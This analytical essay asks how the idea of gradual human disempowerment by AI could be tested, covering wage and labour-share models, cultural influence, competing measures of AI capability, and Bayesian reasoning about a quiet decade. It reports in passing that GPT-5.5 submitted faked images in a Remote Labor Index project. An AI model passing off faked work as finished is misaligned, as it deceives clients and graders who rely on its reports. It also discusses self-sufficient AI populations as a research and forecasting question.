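A wage measures what one more worker is worth to an employer, but influence often depends on what many people can withhold together. Suppose half the workers in the small model go on strike when machines can do 80% of tasks. Output halves, from 5 to 2.5. If they strike when machines can do 95% of tasks, the other half can cover all the human tasks, and output falls only from 10 to 9.5. A strike by half the workforce therefore loses most of its effect on output once wages have collapsed. A strike by everyone would still stop the whole economy until machines could do every task, but it would require extraordinary unity among workers.

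Restrepo similarly writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI nobody would miss them. The bargaining power people get from being able to stop working does seem to have a threshold, at least where workers can easily replace each other.

A government could become steadily less dependent on its workers for tax revenue while their pay is still rising, because that dependence follows labour's share of income more closely than it follows wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, labour's share has already fallen to 62% when machines can do 70% of tasks, which is about where wages peak. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented.

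On a small scale, wages have already grown while labour's share of income fell. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) report that labour's share in the United States fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, which is hard to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the share has been remarkably stable. Autor and Kausik estimate that the decline since 1954 contributed about 16% of wage growth up to 2019. In their model, automation can raise output enough to leave workers better off with a smaller share. If the share had fallen because companies gained market power, they would expect the decline to have hurt wages.

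Autor and Kausik are less optimistic about politics. They point out that monarchs or a few oligarchs often control mineral-rich countries, which tend to have low labour shares and poor records of democratic freedom. Their counterexample is Norway, which invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its economy still needs most of its people to work. Its experience suggests that democracy can survive when a state has a large income from something other than labour, but is weak evidence about what would happen if a state didn't need its citizens' labour at all.

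Armies look more like a bottleneck. As long as a government needs soldiers to put down a protest, the soldiers can refuse, and this may be enough to protect the protesters. However, the protection depends on how many people the government needs and how easily it can replace them, so the general population could lose it long before armies stop needing humans. A government that needed 5,000 technicians instead of 500,000 soldiers could select them for loyalty and pay them well. These technicians would be like the highly skilled workers in Korinek and Suh's extension, who keep gaining while everyone else loses out. Duvenaud's reassurance about indispensable human roles would mean little to people who could not fill them.

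Some jobs matter more for influence than for wages. Korinek and Suh mention judges and lawmakers among the jobs that a society might reserve for humans even when machines could do them. There are too few of these jobs to keep wages up, but a country that reserved them for humans could preserve a good deal of human control after wages collapsed. Korinek and Suh doubt that such a restriction would last if AI judges proved much fairer and less biased than human ones.

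Political effects may also lag well behind economic ones. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the democratisation of South Korea and Taiwan partly to their rulers' need to invest in education and the rule of law, and say it came after two generations. If states respond as slowly when they stop needing their citizens, elections could continue for decades after the economic reason for them has gone. But rulers can abolish elections faster than a society can build the institutions behind them, so these examples may overstate the delay.

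### Why culture has no such threshold

In culture, the tasks that AI cannot yet do give little protection to the people who do the other tasks. A car needs all its parts, but a person can listen to one song by an AI and the next by a human. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI-made stories, songs and pictures are already spreading because they are cheap and easy to personalise, even though the best humans often still do better. Similarly, AI companions spread because most people cannot get unlimited patience and affection from other humans, and an AI can provide something like them even if it cannot do anyone's job.

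Each of these substitutions can shift a little influence over what people hear and believe, whether AI does 5% of human work or 95%. So if the claim is right about culture, the effects should appear early and grow with use. They may grow faster than use if public discussion becomes harder to join without AI as more people rely on it.

Restrepo counts literature and the arts as probably supplementary. In his model, people keep supplementary work only if replacing them would take more computing power than it is worth. That is doubtful for songs and articles, which AI can already produce at very little cost, so people may not keep much of this work.

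As an early example of AI shaping culture, Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later AI models. Models from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the harm was small. The episode shows that an AI can start a cultural pattern, but people chose to share the conversations, so it doesn't show that they are losing control of their culture.

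Only the most extreme part of the cultural argument resembles a threshold. Ideologies that badly harm the communities that hold them have tended to disappear along with those communities. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit would no longer apply if AIs could keep an ideology alive without human believers.

### An alternative with visible harms along the way

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes a series of smaller but noticeable disruptions. These gradually weaken society until an event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with the more familiar idea of a single decisive catastrophe, such as an attack by a superintelligent AI.

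Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. In it, deepfakes and misinformation have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Networks of hacked household devices attack power grids. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the new jobs people had hoped for have appeared.

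In the small model, a similar loss of work comes with higher wages. If the share of tasks that machines can do rises from 50% to 70%, the share left to humans falls by 40%, from 50% to 30%, but wages rise from 2 to 3.3 because displaced workers move straight into the remaining tasks. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, automation is too fast for workers to make that move. The disagreement is largely about how quickly people can change jobs, and unemployment figures could help settle it well before AI can do most human work.

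Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also includes a threshold, the point at which society is too fragile to withstand another shock, but people would see a good deal of damage before society reached it. She allows for temporary recoveries and does not commit to a timescale, so a few calm years would be compatible with her view. The outcome she describes also differs from gradual disempowerment, which could happen in a country that stayed rich and orderly. Hacked power grids would be evidence of growing fragility, but they would not show that people were losing influence.

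### A comfortable period afterwards

Duvenaud thinks people might also live comfortably for a while after the milestone, until a growing machine economy makes land or energy scarce. How long that would last depends heavily on the growth rate. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year after wages collapse, doubling about every four years. If land became scarce after five doublings, the comfortable period would last about 21 years at that rate and 175 years at 2%.

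Wages might not provide people with enough income during this time. Kulveit and colleagues mention ownership of capital, government redistribution and universal basic income as other possible sources. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Such payments would soon become easy to afford in a fast-growing economy. With 18% annual growth, a fixed payment that took up half of all output at the start would take up less than a tenth after ten years.

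Living comfortably would be weak evidence that citizens still controlled their government. Citizens in control could vote themselves a generous income, but a government that no longer answered to them might also keep paying them because it cost so little. The difference might become visible only when land or energy ran short and the payments competed with something the government wanted more.

The claim is therefore consistent with rising wages before the milestone and comfortable lives for decades after it. It would be harder to reconcile with a high labour share of income after the milestone, because in Korinek and Suh's model that share has to fall to a low level once machines can do everything, however well people live. If machines could do all human work as cheaply as people and labour still received 60% of income years later, the proposed mechanism would be wrong.

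## Which milestone, and how to tell that it has been reached

To apply that test, someone has to know when machines can do human work as cheaply as people. The usual description, that AI can substitute for most cognitive labour, is ambiguous. "Most" depends on whether we count tasks or whole jobs. If AI could do 90% of the tasks in every office job but never all of them, it could replace most cognitive labour by the first count and none by the second. "Can" is also ambiguous, because an AI may succeed in an evaluation and still cost too much, or need too much checking, for anyone to use it in place of a person.

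Several measures could stand in for the milestone, and in late 2026 they give very different answers.

### Benchmark scores

AI now does very well on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all of it and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

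Benchmark scores like these are weak evidence that AI can do a job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that designers often calibrate benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with people. Benchmarks also tend to contain problems that are easy to grade, and AI companies sometimes train their models for the test, so progress can look more general than it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a recent speed-up on three metrics, but those metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

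Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried a more realistic test. They gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. The best two models scored 65% on average in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. None met the standard for an employee.

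A score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the job, because an editor could quickly fix some reports that miss a third of the requirements, while others would be useless. One small research organisation is also a narrow sample of cognitive work. But the test shows that a model can lead the benchmarks without being good enough to employ.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures ability in units of human working time. Its time horizon is the length of task, going by how long a skilled human takes, at which an AI succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs an AI on each task several times and fits a curve, which can be written as

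P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because the probability is one half when t = h. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them, since AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a 2,000-hour working year in a little under two years. But no task length corresponds to "most cognitive labour", so a forecaster who uses the time horizon as a milestone has to choose one.

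METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why even an 8-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Like new hires, the people METR times start with no knowledge of the project, so they take longer than an experienced employee would. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. METR expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. People nonetheless often share METR's graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes.

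A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, because a 50% horizon describes average performance. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer considering layoffs would want to know which of these groups the workers' tasks belonged to.

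Statisticians have found further problems with the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely affect the doubling time.

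An error of that size would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. When the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of a milestone by only about four months.

The choice of tasks makes a bigger difference. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed constant, AI would reach a given horizon on the companies' own work about a year and a half later than the estimates implied, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

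Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written earlier in 2026, put the gap for tasks inside AI companies at a factor of 2 or 3. This is much smaller than Naam's gap, though Naam's data are more recent and use a stricter standard of reliability. Redwood Research also found a gap in the other direction on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, where the horizon was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. AI can write its own tests for these tasks and keep correcting its mistakes until the program passes.

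METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on them. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Paid remote projects

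The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring substitution, because human graders compare each AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real projects from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis.

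The Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead. Newer models may do better. US export controls interrupted the July test after 218 projects, but the score would still be 14.6% if the model had failed all the remaining projects.

The median project takes a professional 11.5 hours. If these projects were like METR's tasks, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete well over half of the median-length ones. The comparison is rough because Fable 5 may be older than the model with the 27-hour horizon, but on this index, unlike in programming, projects that took people longer were not generally harder for AI.

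A low score might understate how much work AI could take over. The projects are worth about $600 each on average, and the spending limit for Fable 5 was $150, so a client might find it worthwhile to let an AI try first. The client would save less if a human had to check everything. In one 3D modelling project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model. AI graders can't yet replace human checking, since they overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold.

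AI could also complete projects without replacing freelancers. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, but people will plausibly find new paid work around AI as long as it cannot do the whole job.

### The share of AI research that AI carries out

AI companies can observe their own work in more detail. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research and development is done by AI, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI leads the work, doing most of a task from general instructions while humans supervise.

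Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's internal AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement. The exact percentage deserves some doubt because AI graders did badly on the Remote Labor Index. The increase since February is harder to dismiss, provided the grading didn't change.

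AI could do a large share of the tasks without speeding up progress much, so researchers also try to measure the speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AI progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Outsiders cannot check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

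METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a more transparent method. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a pilot with a single task whose result was easy to measure.

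Open-ended research is harder for AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a test in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers that leading AI agents had produced on their own. Redwood Research nonetheless puts the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. That is about twice its earlier estimate, though Redwood is still much less confident than the AI Futures Project.

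Even if AI fully automated AI research, it would not have replaced most cognitive labour. AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, and their work is unusually well suited to AI.

### Beating professionals, and doing without people

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys, uses a much broader milestone, the point at which AI beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Nobody measures progress towards it directly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of a panel that the institute polled in April and May. Assuming the milestone comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) in 2047.

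The panel's dates are a poor guide to when AI could replace most cognitive labour. A single occupation in which AI lagged would delay the milestone, however many others it had mastered. Employers also don't need an AI that beats nine professionals out of ten, and might choose one that was only average but much cheaper. Most office workers could therefore lose their jobs long before 2047 even if the panel's late dates are right.

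In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes an even more demanding milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population. Such AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. To do so, they would have to run power plants, mine quartz, make chips and repair the robots that did this work. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years.

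The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, their debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never comes. He thinks robots will lack the dexterity and durability of human bodies for a long time, and that machines will mostly automate 95–99% of a physical job while a person does the rest. He also points to tacit knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, he argues, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, even with all the textbooks and machines still there.

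Cotra thinks intelligence limits robots more than their bodies do, and that the shortage of AI chips gives companies a strong reason to automate the factories. She and Lee largely agree on what to watch, such as the quality of robotic hands and the number and cost of humanoid robots. Cotra would also like someone to track how many people the current AI population depends on, which she guesses is tens of millions.

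Self-sufficiency could come far too late to serve as the milestone for gradual disempowerment. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory make all of a society's high-level decisions a decade or more before robots could do everything, while people with cameras and earpieces carried out its instructions. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people. They would be indispensable but have almost no say, unless they refused to cooperate, as Lee hopes they would.

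### How far apart the measures are

What AI can do in a test or a laboratory also differs from what businesses do with it. A quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). These figures give little indication of how much of the work AI does in each business. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. By contrast, at the doubling rate in METR's November update, the time horizon would grow about tenfold in a year.

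| Reading of the milestone | Latest evidence | Source | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a reasoning test that humans can solve | 100% with an adapted set-up, 70.3% with the standard one | ARC Prize | Met with the adapted set-up |
| AI completes day-long, checkable software tasks half the time | Horizon of up to 27 hours | Kinniment and colleagues | Met |
| AI does a research organisation's regular work to its standards | 65% on average in October; no model met the standard in November | Hong and colleagues; Hong | Partly met |
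| AI leads most research at a leading AI company | About 26% | IT之家 | Partly met |
| AI completes most paid remote projects | 16.1% in July | 新智元 | Not met |
| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median forecasts of 2047 and 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute | Not met |
| AI can sustain itself without humans | Perhaps tens of millions of people still needed | Cotra and Lee | Not met |
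| AI does half of all paid work | A quarter of US businesses use AI at all | Census Bureau | Not met |

AI has advanced furthest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and less on those where a client has to accept the result, an organisation has to change how it works, or someone has to repair a machine. The choice of milestone can therefore shift a prediction by decades. A ten-year limit that starts when AI can do day-long software tasks has already begun and will end by 2036. If it starts when AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, it would end in 2057 or 2060, based on the median forecasts.

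### Whether adoption sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect the gap between capability and business use. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out their position. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

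In their November 2026 statement with Rishi Bommasani, which announced a new research organisation, Kapoor and colleagues go further in accepting rapid technical progress. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast society is transformed. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks.

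Kapoor and colleagues think such bottlenecks can change. They ask whether drug testing can become faster, and they criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake. They think the delay between capability and adoption is long but depends partly on policy.

The main reply is that competition will shorten the delay. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that once the capabilities exist, regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks are unlikely to hold up adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. An AI company can also try to take over the work of any supplier that is slow to automate. Cotra expects that earlier AI systems will already have automated much of the industry, so companies could quickly replace those systems with better ones.

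AI agents may strengthen this reply. Factories had to rearrange their machines to benefit from electric motors, whereas an agent can work with the same documents and software as the employee it replaces. It might also do some of the reorganising, such as rewriting old software. This advantage is smaller where the obstacle is a law, a union agreement or a customer who wants to deal with a person.

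Anthropic's figures support Cotra in the case of the AI industry, and the Census and McKinsey figures support Kapoor and colleagues in the case of the rest of the economy. Lee's example of self-driving cars also suggests a long delay. He says that Waymo's cars now basically work, but that most taxis will not be driverless for years because the company has to build factories and get regulatory approval.

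The disagreement is therefore largely about whether other sectors will come to move as fast as the AI industry. Competition can speed up a sector even when its existing firms are cautious, if new firms that rely on AI take their customers. That could happen quickly in advertising or accounting. It is less likely in courts, ministries and armies, where citizens' influence matters most, because they face no such competitors at home. Rivalry between states might still push armies to automate.

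### When the milestone contains the outcome

When adoption is slow or uncertain, forecasters may choose a milestone so late that nothing could delay the outcome any further. Suppose a forecaster predicts that people will lose their influence within ten years of society no longer needing humans. Kulveit and colleagues consider being needed one of the main sources of people's influence, so the condition already assumes that this source has gone. The only open question is whether votes, property and laws can protect people without it, which is a real question but a much narrower one than whether AI will disempower people.

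The definition also makes it hard to tell whether the prediction has failed. Suppose that ten years after society seems to have reached the milestone, citizens can still force their government to change course by going on strike. A defender of the prediction could answer that the government must still need their work, so society has not reached the milestone and the ten years have not started. The same answer would apply to any influence that people keep by withholding their work.

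One way to detect the problem is to try to describe a society that has passed the milestone and avoided the outcome. This is easy if the milestone is that AI can do any desk job for less than a human's wage, since such a society might tax the AI companies, pay its citizens an income and keep holding elections that change its policies. It is much harder if the milestone is that half the population is permanently unemployable, because those people have by definition lost the power to bargain with their work.

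Benchmark scores, time horizons and the Remote Labor Index pass this test easily, since they describe what AI can do and not people's position relative to it. Self-sufficient AI passes only partly, because it assumes that machines can do without human labour throughout the supply chain, which is much of the economic side of the claim. But Cotra's definition concerns what AIs could do if everyone died, and does not specify who gives the orders while people are alive.

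Adoption milestones avoid some of this circularity but can exclude cases that would count against the claim. Suppose a country's citizens vote to keep AI below a third of all paid work. They have kept and used their influence, but a prediction about what follows once AI does half the work would never apply to them. The prediction could be tested only in countries whose citizens could not or did not want to keep AI below half. Anthropic's measure could have a similar problem, since the company expects its numbers to shift if AI developers coordinate to slow down. A capability milestone is less vulnerable, at least to a single country's decision, because the technology would exist whether or not that country used it.

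### Why milestones blur as they approach

A milestone that seems well defined in advance can turn out to be vague once AI gets near it, as has already happened with AGI. Cotra recounts that the policy writer Dean Ball considered Claude Opus 4.5 to be basically AGI, or at least to meet OpenAI's definition of systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". She disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine. But she did not find the dispute very interesting, and she tries to avoid the term "AGI".

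Although Cotra intended self-sufficient AI to be a more concrete milestone, she still expects a period when nobody will be sure whether it has been reached. AIs would do most of the research and robots would be everywhere, but people would still do some tasks, and it would be unclear how hard those people were to replace. The only experiment that could settle this would be to remove the people.

Measurement also gets harder as AI improves. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Harder tasks are expensive to build, partly because someone has to time people doing them. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

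If the milestone is that AI can do 99% of the jobs people now do remotely, people will eventually argue about the few jobs that remain. AI may be unable to do some of them, while laws or customers' preferences reserve others for humans. How these jobs are classified could determine whether the milestone has been reached, but it would make little difference to most people's bargaining power.

The work people are paid to do also changes, because clients stop hiring humans for what AI does well. An up-to-date sample of human work therefore consists increasingly of what AI does badly, and AI could score 20% on a new sample every year while taking over one kind of work after another. A fixed sample, like the projects in the Remote Labor Index, avoids this problem but gradually stops representing what people do for a living.

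If informed observers disagree about when the milestone was reached, with dates ranging from 2030 to 2035, a ten-year limit will expire between 2040 and 2045. If citizens still had their influence in 2042, observers who chose 2030 would say the prediction had failed, while those who chose 2035 would say it had three years left.

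## Whether a quiet decade counts against the claim

The observers in that example agree that AI has reached the milestone. A decade is harder to judge if most people think at the end of it that AI has not. A decade is quiet if measures of human influence, chosen in advance, do not fall below their earlier trend. If 2027 to 2036 is quiet, a defender of gradual disempowerment could argue that the claim predicts a loss of influence only once AI can replace most human labour. On this view, AI could not do that at any point in the decade, so the claim predicted a quiet decade and getting one is no evidence against it.

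This argument is a good defense of the threshold version of the claim, but a much weaker defense of other claims defenders have made. Defenders cannot use it if AI reaches the milestone early in the decade.

### Checking the premises

Kulveit and colleagues never committed to the first premise. If the claim includes their remarks about incremental risk and early disinvestment from human skills, then a decade in which AI improves without early effects counts against it. A defender can drop those remarks and keep the threshold version, but this gives up part of the original claim.

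Even the threshold version allows some measures to change during a quiet decade. In the wage model that predicts a long quiet period, labour's share of income can fall while pay is still rising, and the cultural part of the argument has no threshold. Ten years of steady wages would therefore be unsurprising, but ten years in which AI wrote much of what people read and had no effect on what they believed would be harder to explain.

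The second premise depends on which milestone the defender had in mind. If it was AI completing day-long software tasks, the ten-year limit has already started. The defender also cannot use people's continued influence as evidence that AI has not reached the milestone, since that reasoning assumes the claim it is meant to defend.

The defender's original timeline also matters. The AI Futures Project's forecasters thought that AI able to automate all white-collar work might well arrive before 2028. If it does, at least nine of the ten years will come after the milestone. If it takes until 2040, the second premise is true, but anyone who was confident of the early date will have been wrong about the pace of AI progress. Someone who expected the milestone in the late 2040s will not have made that mistake. The argument therefore works best for people with long timelines, although people with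 short timelines have more reason to worry about the next ten years.

The conclusion is also too strong. Even if an event is likely under one claim, it counts against that claim when it is more likely under an alternative. Suppose a quiet decade has a 95% probability under the threshold version and a 99% probability if people are going to keep their influence anyway. A quiet decade would then be very weak evidence against the threshold version.

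### Three kinds of quiet decade

Calling a decade "quiet" describes what happened to people's influence but not what AI was doing, so three very different decades could fit the description.

In the first case, capability stalls before the milestone. As of late 2026 this looks unlikely, because METR's time horizons are growing so quickly, but an international ban or a war that destroyed chip factories could cause it. Even after a stall, businesses would go on adopting the AI that already exists.

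In the second case, AI becomes able to do most cognitive work but organisations make little use of it. Whether this counts against the claim depends on the reason. If electricity is too scarce to run the systems, the decade shows very little about human influence. If voters, unions and professional bodies hold AI back while companies push hard to use it, people have used their influence to overcome strong commercial pressure, which would be evidence against the part of the argument in which competition forces everyone to use AI.

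In the third case, AI does most cognitive work throughout the decade, but humans keep their influence. Elections change what governments do, ministers obey courts that rule against them, and citizens who no longer have jobs can still get a law repealed. To recognise such a decade, researchers would need to measure something like how closely policy follows public opinion, since labour's share of income would fall whether or not humans kept their influence.

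A decade could start as one kind and end as another. If AI takes over most cognitive work in the eighth year, only the last two or three years are of the third kind, and a defender of the claim can fairly ask for more time.

### What each kind does to the probabilities

Suppose someone begins the decade with a probability of 0.3 for the threshold version, 0.2 for the continuous version and 0.5 for neither. These figures, like all the others in this example, are illustrative. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each hypothesis after a quiet decade:

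P(hypothesis | quiet) = P(hypothesis) × P(quiet | hypothesis) / P(quiet).

P(quiet) is the sum of the products on top of the fraction for all three hypotheses.

Suppose that, if AI does not reach the milestone, a quiet decade has a probability of 0.95 under the threshold version, 0.5 under the continuous version and 0.95 if neither is true. The figure for the continuous version is lower because people would go on using more AI, and each increase should reduce their influence, but it is not very low because the loss might be too small to measure. Multiplying these probabilities by the priors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 gives 0.285, 0.1 and 0.475, which add up to 0.86. Dividing each product by 0.86 gives updated probabilities of about 0.33, 0.12 and 0.55.

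The threshold version has become slightly more probable, but only because the continuous version has become less probable. Its odds against "neither" are still three to five, because a quiet decade was equally probable under both. The probability that one of the two versions is right has fallen from 0.5 to 0.45.

Suppose AI does most of the work throughout the decade, and the probability of a quiet decade is then 0.2 under the threshold version, 0.1 under the continuous version and 0.9 if neither is true. A quiet decade is still possible under the threshold version because institutions may outlast the conditions that produced them. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.06, 0.02 and 0.45, which rescale to about 0.11, 0.04 and 0.85. The combined probability of the two versions falls from 50% to about 15%.

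After a decade in which AI is capable but little used, the probability of the threshold version is between 0.11 and 0.33, depending on how that version is read. People might lose influence once AI *could* replace them, since an employer can threaten to automate a job without doing it, or only once AI *has* replaced them. The table includes both readings, with the probability of a quiet decade in brackets.

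| | Threshold version | Continuous version | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decade | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Capability stalls | 0.33 (0.95) | 0.12 (0.5) | 0.55 (0.95) |
| AI is capable but little used, and influence depends on what AI does | 0.32 (0.95) | 0.16 (0.7) | 0.53 (0.95) |
| AI is capable but little used, and influence depends on what AI could do | 0.23 (0.6) | 0.18 (0.7) | 0.60 (0.95) |
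| AI does most of the work | 0.11 (0.2) | 0.04 (0.1) | 0.85 (0.9) |

The last row depends most on the 0.2, which reflects how long the threshold version allows between the milestone and the loss of influence. If that lag is often longer than ten years, a quiet decade is more probable. Raising the 0.2 to 0.6 and changing nothing else leaves the threshold version at 0.28, barely below where it started. Raising it to 0.8 leaves the threshold version at 0.34, so ten years of AI doing most of the work without any loss of influence would have made that version more probable. A defender who has not said how long the lag is can choose the figure after seeing what happened.

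The starting probabilities matter less than one might think. Someone who starts as a firm believer, with 0.6 for the threshold version and 0.2 for each of the other two hypotheses, ends the third kind of decade with 0.38, 0.06 and 0.56. Their confidence that one of the two versions is right falls from 0.8 to 0.44.

In a stall, the most important figure is the 0.5 for the continuous version. If people barely increased their use of AI during the decade, that version would predict little loss, and the probability of a quiet decade under it might be 0.9. The results would then be 0.30, 0.19 and 0.51, almost the same as at the start. The defender's argument would be nearly right, since we would have learned almost nothing from the decade.

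These calculations assume that AI is equally likely to reach the milestone under all three hypotheses, which may be false. A public that keeps its influence might use it to slow AI down. A missed milestone would then be weak evidence that the public still had influence.

### If early signs would count, so does their absence

Defenders of the claim sometimes point to early signs. Duvenaud said that gradual disempowerment was already happening in a few small ways. A researcher who found that governments had begun to ignore public opinion as they adopted AI would surely publish the finding as support. But if seeing a sign would raise the probability of the claim, then by the rules of probability, not seeing it must lower that probability.

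Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, named the general rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The probability that someone gives a hypothesis now must equal the average of the probabilities they would give it after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

A quiet decade and an eventful one need not change the claim's probability by the same amount. In the stalled decade above, quiet had a probability of 0.86 and lowered the combined probability of the two versions from 0.5 to about 0.45. An eventful decade had a probability of only 0.14 but would have raised the combined probability to 0.82. The weighted average is 0.86 × 0.45 + 0.14 × 0.82, or 0.5 again. A defender can therefore consistently treat a quiet decade as weak evidence against the claim and an eventful one as strong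 evidence for it, but it is inconsistent to give a quiet decade no weight at all while still counting an eventful one in the claim's favour.

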